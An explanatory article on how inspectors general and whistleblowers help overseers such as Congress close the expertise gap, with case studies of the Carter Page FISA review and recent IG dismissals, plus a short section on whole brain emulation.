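# Inspectors general and whistleblower channels as substitutes for overseer expertise

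## What overseers cannot see, and who can tell them

Oversight means checking how people use power or money they hold on someone else's behalf. A legislature oversees government agencies, a court oversees officials when people challenge their decisions, and a company's board oversees its managers. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of the US Congress and their staff, defines congressional oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programmes, activities and policy implementation.

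Overseers usually know less about the work they oversee than the people who do it. The expertise gap is the difference between what the overseen know about their work and what the overseer can find out or understand. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that bureaucracies widen this gap on purpose by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. The law can make this easier for them. Under a US statute of 1946, congressional committees must watch the agencies continuously by studying the reports and data that the agencies submit, so officials with something to hide write much of the evidence about themselves.

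Overseers can learn some of what they cannot see through an insider channel, which is any arrangement by which a person within an organisation passes knowledge of it to an overseer. The US federal government has two well-developed ones: inspectors general, who are officials who audit and investigate an agency from within, and whistleblowers, who are employees or other insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

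### Missing facts and missing understanding

How much an insider can help depends on what the overseer lacks, and there are two quite different things to lack.

Suppose a woman owns a café and the till comes up short most Fridays. A waiter tells her that the manager cancels cash sales after the customers have left and keeps the money. She lacked this information, but she needs no training to understand it, and she can check it by comparing the till's log of cancelled sales with the staff rota.

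Suppose a man has an operation on his back and gets worse. A nurse who was in the room tells him privately that the surgeon chose the wrong procedure. The hospital gives him the scans, the notes and the surgeon's written reasons. He reads every page, but he doesn't understand enough medicine to tell whether a scan like his calls for that procedure, and more documents wouldn't give him that understanding.

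A waiter who reports a problem with the till can point the café owner to a log that she can check herself. Once she has looked at it, she no longer has to trust the waiter, who could be a liar with a grudge and still be right about the till. A nurse who disagrees with a surgeon cannot easily give a patient this kind of help. The surgeon is better qualified, and the patient has to decide whom to believe on grounds other than the medicine. The nurse could teach him enough spinal surgery to judge for himself, but that would take years.

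She can still point to the one page that matters, or suggest what to ask a second surgeon. Most usefully, she may know that the surgeon skipped a test required by the hospital's own rules, a fact the patient can check. Insiders can often turn a question of judgement into a question of fact in this way, provided that a written rule already covers the conduct. They mostly cannot do this when the work is new and no such rule exists.

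Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, treat the expertise gap as a problem of hidden knowledge and argue that it determines whether a legislature loses control of the tasks it delegates. A legislature can keep every power to reward and punish an agency and still have no control if it cannot tell which of the agency's actions to reward and which to punish.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

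Political scientists usually divide oversight into two kinds, using names from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer looks for problems itself. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up a system that lets other people complain, and waits for them to do so. Magazinnik's MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, list typical examples of each. In police patrol oversight, Congress reads documents, commissions scientific studies, sends people into the field and holds hearings. In fire alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the standing to challenge agencies in court, and makes it easier for them to organise.

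McCubbins and Schwartz were answering a common complaint that Congress neglected oversight because it did so little patrolling. They start from the premise that members of Congress want to win re-election. Patrols take a lot of work and mostly turn up things no voter cares about. Alarms shift that work to people with a grievance, and a member who responds to one gets credit for fixing something a constituent cares about. On this view, a Congress that rarely patrols may still have its agencies under control.

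Later work has complicated this picture. Magazinnik contrasts it with political scientist Rachel Potter's view that agencies adapt to whatever procedures Congress imposes rather than just taking orders, and that because they move first, they can arrange the rules to suit themselves. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping Tabs on the Executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive more often and in more ways than scholars had supposed.

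A more awkward difficulty is that an alarm may be false. Lupia and McCubbins identify three ways a legislator can learn what an agency is doing, each with a serious drawback. She can look for herself, but that takes up the time she meant to save by delegating. She can ask the officials, who have the information but may not want to share it. Or she can listen to a knowledgeable third party, who may have his own aims and can mislead her.

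In their model, how much a legislator can learn from an informant depends on the informant's motives. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, and each person wants the outcome nearest to his or her own ideal point. Suppose the legislator's ideal is 0.3 and current policy is at 0.5. An agency proposes a change, and she cannot tell whether it would move policy to 0.35, which she would welcome, or to 0.9, which she would hate. An informant knows. If his ideal is 0.2, he ranks the three outcomes as she does, and she can take his word. If his ideal is 0.8, he ranks them in the opposite order, so he has a reason to deceive her in either case. In the full model, lying can also leave the informant worse off, and the legislator may be unsure what he wants. She therefore needs to know something about his incentives before she can learn from his report, and a legislature can improve the reports it receives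 by shaping those incentives.

Whistleblowers are a kind of alarm, and *Oversight or Abdication*, a short Federalist Society post on inspectors general and Congress, also classes them that way. They are unusual because they work inside the agency, while the citizens and interest groups in the 1984 account stand outside it and notice what it does to them. A farmer who was refused a permit does not know about the memo that told staff to refuse everyone in his county. A whistleblower may have read that memo or written it, but she also works for the people she is reporting.

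Inspectors general actively look for problems, so they belong with the patrols, but they work inside the agencies they examine. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 established by statute. They report to both the agency head and Congress, and working inside the agency lets their staff build the expertise to examine its programmes in depth. Laguarda's *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* describes them as "hard-wired" into the executive branch and argues that they are valuable to Congress because they know the host agency well and are independent of it. According to the Federalist Society post, they have far more staff and resources than congressional committees, and their creation largely relieved Congress of its own investigative work.

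Lupia and McCubbins define a police patrol as a search in which a legislator makes the effort to look and then knows the true state of the world. That describes the café owner and her till log fairly well, but not the patient, who has looked at everything and still lacks the understanding to judge it. A resident searcher such as an inspector general partly solves this problem, because someone who spends ten years auditing a weapons programme learns a good deal about weapons. But the inspector general has that understanding, and Congress receives only a report. If Congress could not have judged the weapons programme, it may not be able to judge the report either.

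### Six steps from knowledge to action

Six things must happen for an overseer to benefit, and keep benefiting, from the knowledge of an insider, such as an engineer at an agency that inspects bridges.

A whistleblower has to be close enough to the records, and skilled enough, to notice that this year's readings repeat last year's to the last decimal. She has to decide to speak, even though she would lose nothing by staying silent. She has to reach someone who has the power to act and whom the law allows her to tell. That person has to understand her complaint. Copied readings take five minutes to understand, but a complaint that the agency's formula for metal fatigue does not suit one type of steel may take months, or never be understood. The recipient then has to act, for example by opening an investigation or closing a bridge. The whistleblower also has to keep her job, her career and,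 in some posts, the security clearance she needs to work.

If each of the first five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 59 cases in 100 end in action. Survival affects the next case instead. The bridge may be safe by the time the agency dismisses the engineer, but her colleagues will have seen what happened to her and will remember it when they find something themselves.

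The overseer sees only the reports that arrive, so an absence of complaints could mean either that nothing is wrong at an agency or that nobody there dares to speak.

### Whole brain emulation

All of this assumes that insiders are separate people, each with their own history and conscience, so that if one keeps quiet, another may not. Whole brain emulation, a proposed technology, would put that assumption in doubt. It would run a model of a particular person's brain on a computer, so that the model thinks as that person does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, describes the aim as a computational model that matches the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. It distinguishes this from simulation, which only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate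 her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

The template is the person whose brain is scanned. Present scanning methods destroy the brain because technicians have to fix it chemically, slice or expand it, and image it piece by piece. An operator could run the resulting data many times. Each running copy would begin with the template's memories, character and loyalties, then diverge from the others as its experiences differed. An emulated official would be an emulation that holds a public office or does an agency's work. A whole department of them might come from a few templates, or from one.

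Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked the tracing of 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Mapping of the fruit fly is much further along. In September 2026 a consortium published the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) calls this the largest whole-brain map so far. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

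Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. Biologists have had the wiring of the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, for nearly four decades, but Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) still describes simulating it as an open problem. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog post from Nexithon Technologies, points out that this fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules by which experience changes the connections. An official emulated with the same defect could not form memories either.

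News reports also use "digital twin" for something else. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a Stanford project, announced in November 2026, that will train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people. Such imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so the result would be a simulation in the sense above.

Forecasts for human brain emulation vary with what one expects of AI. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says it is "likely a few decades away". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, considers AI systems that could do most of the research themselves. It estimates that emulation would still take roughly a year or more from that point, because growing neurons for experiments, preparing tissue and trying the method on animals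 take time however capable the AI is.

The same memo describes and rejects the usual case for putting emulated people in positions of trust. According to that case, during a dangerous period, such as the arrival of AI systems more capable than people, the world might have too few individuals whom others trust to make or check important decisions. Emulation would let it copy the ones it has. A government that trusted one judge could put copies of her in fifty offices without working out what makes her trustworthy or how to build that into a machine.

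The memo's first objection to emulations is their cost. By its rough estimates, made with an AI model's help, running one at human speed would take about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost some $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Fidelity is a worse problem, because small chemical changes alter people's personality and judgement, and an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave like someone drunk or insane. The memo also argues that putting emulations on oversight bodies would add little legitimacy while living people with AI tools can do the job. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's.

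## How an inspector general finds out what an agency knows

Before federal agencies had inspectors general, they checked their own work, often with few resources and little urgency, according to Hempowicz's (2021) testimony to a House subcommittee for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. By early 1976, congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, and weak audit and investigation units within it. A House committee proposed putting those units under one official, who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress created the post that year.

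Two years later the Inspector General Act of 1978 set up such offices in 12 departments and large agencies. The Senate committee that handled the bill wanted to end a conflict of interest, because auditors had been working for the people whose programmes they audited. An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates, and must also recommend improvements and keep the agency's head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems and of progress in fixing them.

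The Congressional Research Service counts 70 statutory IGs, 63 of them covered by the Act. The other seven, including the CIA's, have their own statutes. Congress extended the Act to smaller bodies, such as the National Science Foundation, in 1988. In 2008 it gave IGs access to independent lawyers, so they don't have to take legal advice from an agency they are investigating. The same law created the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates the offices and looks into allegations against IGs. Amendments in 2022 dealt mostly with removals and vacancies.

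The President appoints half of the 70 inspectors general (IGs) with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the rest. The law requires them to disregard party and choose people with ability in accounting, auditing, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration or investigations. The list doesn't include knowledge of the agency's own subject, so the Department of Energy's IG need not know any physics, even though the department maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The CIA's IG, however, must have experience in foreign intelligence.

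An IG's office gains the missing knowledge by staying with the same agency, where its staff can return to the same programmes year after year. They learn which forms agency staff fill in carelessly and which database nobody trusts. About 13,800 people worked in IG offices in the 2025 fiscal year, an average of just under 200 per office.

### Records, witnesses and complaints

An IG's most important power is direct access to the agency's records. The legal scholar Shirin Sinnar writes in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (2012) that this access covers classified information and even material that the government could withhold from a court as a state secret. An agency head cannot forbid an audit or investigation, except in some cases on national security grounds. IGs can also put witnesses under oath and subpoena documents.

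An IG with access to records can sometimes learn what insiders know without waiting for one of them to speak. Even if the bridge engineer keeps quiet about the copied readings, an auditor can find them in the file. But the auditor has to know which file to open, and some of what insiders know is never recorded.

Testimony can be harder for an IG to get than documents. Most IGs cannot compel testimony from anyone who has left the government, so an official under investigation can resign and stop answering questions. Hempowicz asked Congress in 2021 to close this gap. Congress had by then given the power to compel such testimony to the Defense Department's IG and to two bodies that oversaw pandemic spending, but not to the other IGs.

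Agencies have also resisted opening their records. Sinnar describes delays in access during the Homeland Security IG's long investigation of the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian whom the United States had sent to Syria. Rosenberg (2014), in *Why agency IGs are more bark than bite*, reported that nearly four dozen IGs wrote to congressional committee leaders in 2014 to protest their lack of access.

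Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which strengthened IGs' access to agency records. It also exempted them from a privacy law that restricted computerised comparisons between agencies' databases. An IG can now, for example, check a list of benefit recipients against another agency's payroll without following that law's procedures.

Employees can also bring complaints to an IG, usually through a hotline, and the Act requires the IG to protect their identity. That protection is less effective in a small office. If only three people attended a meeting, their manager may guess which of them described it.

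CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 825,027 hotline complaints and 15,916 closed investigations. That is about 52 complaints for every closed investigation, though some complaints may have led to audits or gone to other agencies. Staff in each office have to decide which few complaints to pursue.

### Audits, investigations and reports

An audit examines a programme, whereas an investigation examines what particular people did. The Department of Veterans Affairs' IG audited how long veterans waited for care at several facilities in one regional network. It also investigated whether employees at a medical centre in Salisbury, North Carolina, had manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals. In Alaska, it inspected medical care at a single site. Inspections are usually narrower than audits, and their standards require less evidence.

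An investigation can lead to prosecution or dismissal, but an audit leads to recommendations, which the agency can refuse. Wright (2019), in *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, attributes the influence of inspectors general mostly to informal pressure. They can publish their findings, bring the agency bad press and anger from Congress, or refer a case to law enforcement.

The law makes it hard for an agency to withhold bad news. An IG must post audits and recommendations online within three days of giving the agency the final version. Twice a year, the IG also sends the agency head a report summarizing the office's work, including recommendations the agency has not carried out, and the head must send it to Congress within 30 days. The IG reports "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to the agency head immediately in a "seven-day letter", which the head must send to Congress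 within seven days. The head may not change what the IG wrote in either report. Whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies have a separate procedure for "urgent concerns".

Many of the semiannual reports go unread. Hempowicz told Congress that five former IGs had singled them out as a drain on their offices. The law then required each report to include 22 items, including counts such as the number of reports the office had issued. An office can raise that number by splitting one long report in two, and Hempowicz argued that such requirements push IGs towards easier, less important work.

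### Two masters

An IG reports both within the executive branch and to Congress, and each reporting line makes the other more useful. As a member of the executive branch, an IG can see documents that the agency might fight to keep from a congressional committee. Officials have a reason to cooperate because the IG can then go to Congress.

The arrangement also exposes an IG to criticism from two sides. In *Monitoring Government* (1993), which draws on interviews with past IGs, Paul Light reports that some people in the executive branch thought IGs had too much discretion, while some in Congress thought they had too little autonomy.

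An IG needs the goodwill of agency staff, and Sinnar suggests that some IGs may hold back their strongest proposals to keep it. Agencies can also push back. In 2004 the CIA's IG criticised the agency's extreme interrogations of suspected terrorists, and went on investigating the abuse of detainees. In 2007 the CIA opened an investigation of the IG's office, which then had to accept a "quality control" officer and an ombudsman to hear complaints against the IG. More direct methods include removing an IG or cutting the office's budget.

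### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 the FBI came to suspect that Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, was an agent of Russia. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 lets a special court authorise secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents. Between October 2016 and June 2017, that court approved four applications to watch Page. A different judge considered each one, and the surveillance lasted about 11 months.

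A FISA application starts with an FBI case agent, who collects the facts. A lawyer in the Department of Justice (DOJ) uses them to draft the application, senior officials approve it, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power. Nobody represents the target before the judge, and usually nobody can challenge the order afterwards, whereas a defendant can challenge an ordinary search warrant. The lawyer, the officials and the judge therefore all depend on what the case agent passes on.

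The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) drew on more than a million documents and over 170 interviews. It found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application. The FBI repeated all seven in the three renewals and added ten more, for a total of 17.

One omission was that Page had been an approved "operational contact" for another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told that agency about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer. The FBI used those dealings as evidence against him without telling the court that he had reported them.

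Other errors concerned Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whose reports supplied all the evidence that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election. The FBI told the court that Steele's earlier work had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". According to the agent who handled him, most of it had not been corroborated and none had been used in criminal proceedings. When the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, the source contradicted important parts of the reports. In two of the renewals, the FBI told the court only that the source had been "truthful and cooperative", which made it sound as if the source had backed Steele up.

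The worst episode came in June 2017, when the FBI supervisor who had to swear to the final application wanted to know for certain whether Page had ever been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer asked the agency's liaison, who replied by email that, as the liaison recalled, Page had or still had a relationship with the agency. The lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into the email and sent it to the supervisor, who signed the application. When the IG's office discovered the change, it promptly told the Attorney General and the FBI Director.

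Most of this was in files the judges never saw, so they could not have found it by reading the applications more carefully or understanding them better. Asking the right question did not help either. In September 2016, the DOJ lawyer drafting the first application asked the case agent whether Page had a relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the FBI already had information to the contrary.

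The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2020), called omissions the most prevalent problem and said it was "necessarily hamstrung" without accurate and complete facts. It partly blamed the DOJ lawyer, who had accepted the agent's answer and overlooked damaging information in other documents. It ordered lawyers to state in future that, to the best of their knowledge, an application fairly reflects any information that might cast doubt on it. The government itself concluded that the third and fourth Page applications were unlawful.

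The IG asked only whether the FBI had followed its rules and whether improper motives had influenced it, not whether investigating the Trump campaign was wise. The IG concluded that the FBI had sufficient grounds to open the investigation, and found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had affected the decision. The IG could be much more definite about the applications because FBI policy required every factual statement in them to be "scrupulously accurate". The office could check the applications against the FBI's files and list the differences, and a reader who knows nothing about counterintelligence can follow that list.

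The review was less successful at explaining why the errors happened. The IG found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had intended to mislead anyone, but did not get satisfactory explanations from them. Many said they did not remember, or had not thought the information important. Two witnesses outside the department refused interviews, and the IG could not compel them. The findings also came more than two years after the surveillance ended.

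### Twenty-nine other applications

On the day the Page review came out, the IG began an audit to find out whether other applications had similar problems. The FBI already had a system for preventing such problems, the Woods Procedures, which it adopted in 2001 after the surveillance court raised concerns in November 2000 about errors in 75 applications. The procedures require agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application.

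The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) covered 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the original file for four of them. Auditors found apparent errors or inadequately supported statements in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 per application.

After its own checks, the DOJ told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. It considered four of them material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision. The IG counted, by coincidence, another 209 statements that lacked adequate support in the file, although the FBI later found support elsewhere. The FBI then inventoried its files for more than 7,000 applications since January 2015. At least 183 files were missing or incomplete.

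Many of the errors were trivial. For example, one application quoted a religious passage when the target's social media post had only given the reference. One of the four material errors was much more serious, because the application said the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that the target had done so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.

The DOJ emphasised that most of the errors were minor and that none invalidated an authorisation (Gordon 2020). The IG replied that even small mistakes expose flaws in a process the court relies on. Both could be right, but the audit cannot show that the other applications were sound. Auditors checked each statement against its file but did not look for relevant facts that agents had left out, and such omissions were the main problem in the Page case. They also chose the 29 applications by judgement rather than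 at random, so nobody can use them to estimate an error rate for the 3,399 applications of this kind that the FBI made over those five years.

### Counting the results

CIGIE puts the potential savings from IGs' work in fiscal 2025 at $65.6 billion, or about $17 for every dollar of their budgets. Most of this is money that agencies might save if they followed auditors' recommendations: about $22.1 billion in spending that the auditors questioned and about $22.9 billion that they thought agencies could put to better use. These amounts come from the recommendations themselves, and agencies do not have to agree with them.

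The remaining $20.6 billion comes from investigations and includes fines, restitution and settlements, which the government may never collect in full. On this part alone, the return is a little over $5 per dollar.

The totals also vary widely from year to year. The sum that IGs thought agencies could put to better use fell from $74.6 billion in 2023 to $26.4 billion in 2024. A few very large recommendations could account for that drop, so it is poor evidence of how well the inspectors worked. Dollar figures leave out some of the most important work. The Page review, for example, was about the accuracy of evidence, and its value does not show up as savings.

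Another way to judge IGs is by whether agencies follow their recommendations. In 2018, 73 IGs made more than 7,000 recommendations. In *Shining a Brighter Light on the Work of Our Federal Watchdogs*, the Project On Government Oversight complains that agencies fail to act far too often, leaving thousands of recommendations unimplemented. Some of those may be bad advice, and others may take years to carry out, so the count alone doesn't measure how much agencies are neglecting.

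### What the scholars make of them

Light's book examines the dominance of compliance monitoring, which means checking whether people followed the rules. The Niskanen Center's *Oversight is good news for state capacity* argues that too much of it makes agencies cling to procedure and avoid sensible risks. A programme can also follow every rule and still not work, but IGs would have an obvious reason to favour compliance monitoring, because a broken rule is easier to prove than a bad judgement and easier for Congress to understand.

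IGs sometimes go further. Sinnar studied five reviews of national security practices after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In one, published in 2003, the DOJ's IG condemned the harsh and prolonged detention of hundreds of immigrants for the harm it did to innocent people, even though government lawyers had judged the detentions lawful and a legal challenge was still pending. However, none of the five reviews considered whether the government had violated anyone's constitutional rights.

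Sinnar's strongest example of what access can achieve is from 2007, when the same office revealed that the FBI had obtained telephone records hundreds of times by falsely telling phone companies in "exigent letters" that it had already requested grand jury subpoenas. The practice was secret, so nobody affected could have known to sue. The FBI's use of the letters dropped sharply once it knew the IG was investigating, and it later banned them.

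*Protecting Rights from Within*, the longer version of Sinnar's study, is more sober about what followed. The five reviews varied considerably in independence and rigour, and even the stronger ones mostly brought no remedy for victims or consequences for senior officials. After banning exigent letters, the FBI claimed a new legal basis for asking companies for phone records, and by 2012 Congress had not acted on the IG's request to control it. Still, IGs compare well with some alternatives. *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (Sinnar 2015) contrasts an IG who exposed violations and prompted reform with a civil rights office that struggled for influence under several administrations.

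Sinnar would give IGs somewhat stronger investigative powers, such as the power to subpoena testimony from former officials, but she is wary of giving them the power to enforce their recommendations. In her view, IGs can criticise agencies as bluntly as they do partly because they cannot force agencies to change.

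## How inspectors general are removed, starved or replaced

An IG who criticises an agency can lose the job for it. The President may dismiss the IGs he appoints, and agency heads may dismiss the ones they appoint. Congress has required them to explain removals in increasing detail, but for most IGs it has never required a good reason. One exception is the Postal Service's IG, whom the service's governors can remove only for cause.

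The Inspector General Act of 1978 required a President who removed an IG to tell both houses of Congress why, but it set no deadline, so he could explain after the dismissal. In 2008 Congress required the explanation in writing 30 days before the removal, which gives its members time to object and the IG time to finish work. The explanation could still lack substance. When President Trump removed IGs in 2020, he wrote to Congress little more than that he no longer had full confidence in them.

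In 2022 Congress therefore required a "substantive rationale" for removing an IG, with detailed, case-specific reasons. It also limited who can fill in after a removal. The IG's deputy takes over by default, and the President may choose someone else only from the senior staff of IGs' offices. Without this limit, the President could remove an IG and give the job to a manager the IG had been investigating.

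### The removals

When Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, he removed all the IGs he had inherited, about 15. Members of Congress objected, and he later rehired several. His successors mostly left IGs alone. Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one, and each alleged a cause, according to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

Trump removed five inspectors general in 2020. *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, a page by the watchdog group American Oversight, lists what some of them had been doing. Michael Atkinson, the IG for the intelligence agencies, had passed a whistleblower's complaint about Trump to Congress. Christi Grimm, at the Department of Health and Human Services, had reported shortages of supplies and tests early in the Covid pandemic. Steve Linick, at the State Department, was investigating alleged misconduct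 by the Secretary of State.

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 IGs without giving Congress notice. Each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities". Trump called the dismissals "a very common thing to do" and said of the IGs, "They're not my people."

A dismissal of 17 people is hard to tie to any one investigation. Party doesn't fully explain it either. CREW's *Trump's gutting of oversight bodies makes Congress's role more critical*, an advocacy group's analysis from November 2026, covers IGs together with the heads of a few other oversight bodies. It finds that Democratic presidents had nominated about 63% of those Trump removed, so Republicans had nominated more than a third.

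Some later removals came soon after the IG had criticized the agency. On 10 February 2025 Paul Martin, the IG of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had undermined the agency's checks on $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid. Trump dismissed him the next day. The dismissal email gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Trump fires USAID inspector general*. In May 2025 René Rocque, the acting IG at the Department of Education, wrote to House committees that her office was examining the effects of mass layoffs and that the department was denying it documents and access to staff. Trump replaced her 12 days later. By Pasternak's count, Trump had removed 21 IGs in his second term by early 2026.

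After Rocque's removal, her staff finished the review, and in June 2026 the office reported that the layoffs had hindered activities that Congress requires. Newhouse (2026), in *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*, notes that Rocque seems to have lost her post over that report. The report came out more than a year after her letter and included a section on what the department had refused to provide.

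### A ruling without a remedy

Eight of the 17 IGs, led by Robert Storch of the Defense Department, sued in February 2025 for reinstatement and back pay. Judge Ana Reyes refused their request for emergency relief the day they made it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. At a hearing in March, she questioned whether reinstating them made practical sense, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*.

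In September 2025 Judge Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law by firing the inspectors general without giving Congress notice or reasons. But she refused to reinstate them because they had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a court could not remedy later, for instance with money. She noted that if she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the notice and reasons, wait 30 days and fire them again.

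On this reasoning, the law guarantees an IG only about one more month in the job. That month can matter, since Martin could have used it to brief Congress on the aid money, and committees could have asked the White House what was wrong with his work. But if a President skips the notice, the month has passed by the time a judge rules, and the judge may decide that its loss is too minor to justify reinstating the IG.

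In October 2025, after the ruling, Trump dismissed the IG of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or reasons, according to Pasternak. A trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, so another court could still reinstate an IG dismissed without notice.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened the President's general power to dismiss officials. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law let a President remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court had upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, but it overruled that decision by six votes to three.

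The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning that Article II gives the executive power to the President alone, so anyone else who uses it acts on his behalf and must answer to him. In the majority's view, he can ensure this only if he can dismiss them at will. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that its early interpreters disagreed about it. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be different, since the Court let the Fed's governors keep their removal protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*.

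The ruling does not directly affect most IGs, because they had no for-cause protection. It mainly limits the protection Congress could give them in the future. Reformers who want to let a President dismiss an IG only for misconduct would have to explain why IGs differ from FTC commissioners.

They could argue that an IG has less executive power than the FTC, which makes binding rules for private businesses, judges cases against them and sues them. An IG mostly examines the government and can only recommend changes. But IGs also subpoena contractors and investigate crimes, and the Court declined to say where executive power ends.

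The Court also did not decide whether Congress may make a President wait 30 days and give reasons before removing an inspector general. The President's lawyers could argue that any condition burdens a power that belongs to him alone. The Justice Department made that argument about the duty to give reasons in 1977, under President Carter, while Congress was considering the bill. Supporters of the rule can answer that the President can still remove the inspector general after a month.

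It is also unclear whether IGs are principal officers under the Constitution, whom only the President supervises, or inferior officers, who work under someone else. An IG works under the general supervision of an agency head, which suggests an inferior officer, although the head cannot stop most investigations. IGs appointed by agency heads fit the description of an inferior officer better. In *United States v. Perkins*, a nineteenth-century case, the Court said that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers when it lets department heads appoint them.

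*Slaughter* did not overrule *Perkins* or even cite it. In *Slaughter's Silence* (2026), the legal scholar Nick Bednar concludes that the decision is best read as covering principal officers only. But he also points out that Chief Justice Roberts wrote throughout of the President's "subordinates", a word that could include almost everyone in the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service raises the related question of whether the President may now directly dismiss an inferior officer whom an agency head appointed. If so, an IG at a small agency could lose the job even with the agency head's support.

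The same uncertainty affects the auditors and investigators who work for IGs. Most are civil servants, whom the government can legally dismiss only for reasons that promote the efficiency of the service. The administration has bypassed that law by dismissing some federal employees directly under Article II. Judge Jesse Furman rejected the practice in October 2026 (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge allowed an immigration judge's challenge to such a dismissal to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Higher courts may disagree with both rulings.

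### Empty posts and friendly successors

A President can also weaken an IG's office by leaving the top post empty. *Weakening the watchdogs*, Piper's analysis for the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, found that 32% of Senate-confirmed IG posts were vacant when Trump took office in 2025 and over 70% were vacant about a year later. For November 2026, CREW counted 22 vacancies among 40 oversight posts, five of which are not IG posts. All 22 posts had been empty for more than a year.

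An acting IG may do the job well, as Rocque's letter suggests. But a President can replace her without asking the Senate to confirm anyone, and she has a reason not to annoy him if she hopes for the permanent post.

The President can also fill the post with an ally. Pasternak cites a finding by the trade publication *Government Executive* that six of the first eight IGs Trump appointed in his second term had held political or policy jobs under him. At least three had worked for the head of the agency they now oversee. The law requires the President to choose IGs without regard to party, but it does not bar appointing people with these ties.

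NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (2026), a news investigation based partly on interviews with 11 current and former staff of IGs' offices, gives the clearest account of what such an appointment can change. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, Doug Collins, before becoming the IG of his department (the VA) in August 2025. The investigation reports that Mason ended her office's early alerts about alarming problems after Collins's office complained that they distracted senior staff. It also reports that the IG's office used to offer congressional committees a briefing a week before an important report came out, but now briefs them only on request, on the day of release.

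Mason confirmed both changes and said the alerts were burdensome and had little effect. She said she passes the Secretary's concerns to her staff but makes the final decisions alone, and that her office remains independent.

Drafts that NOTUS obtained show that Mason also cut whole sections from at least one report. These sections dealt with what medical staff had told investigators about how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the VA's health system. Mason told her staff that the subject was outside the report's scope. She told NOTUS that medical staff who raise concerns about shortages are giving their "perception", and that including it would be "hearsay".

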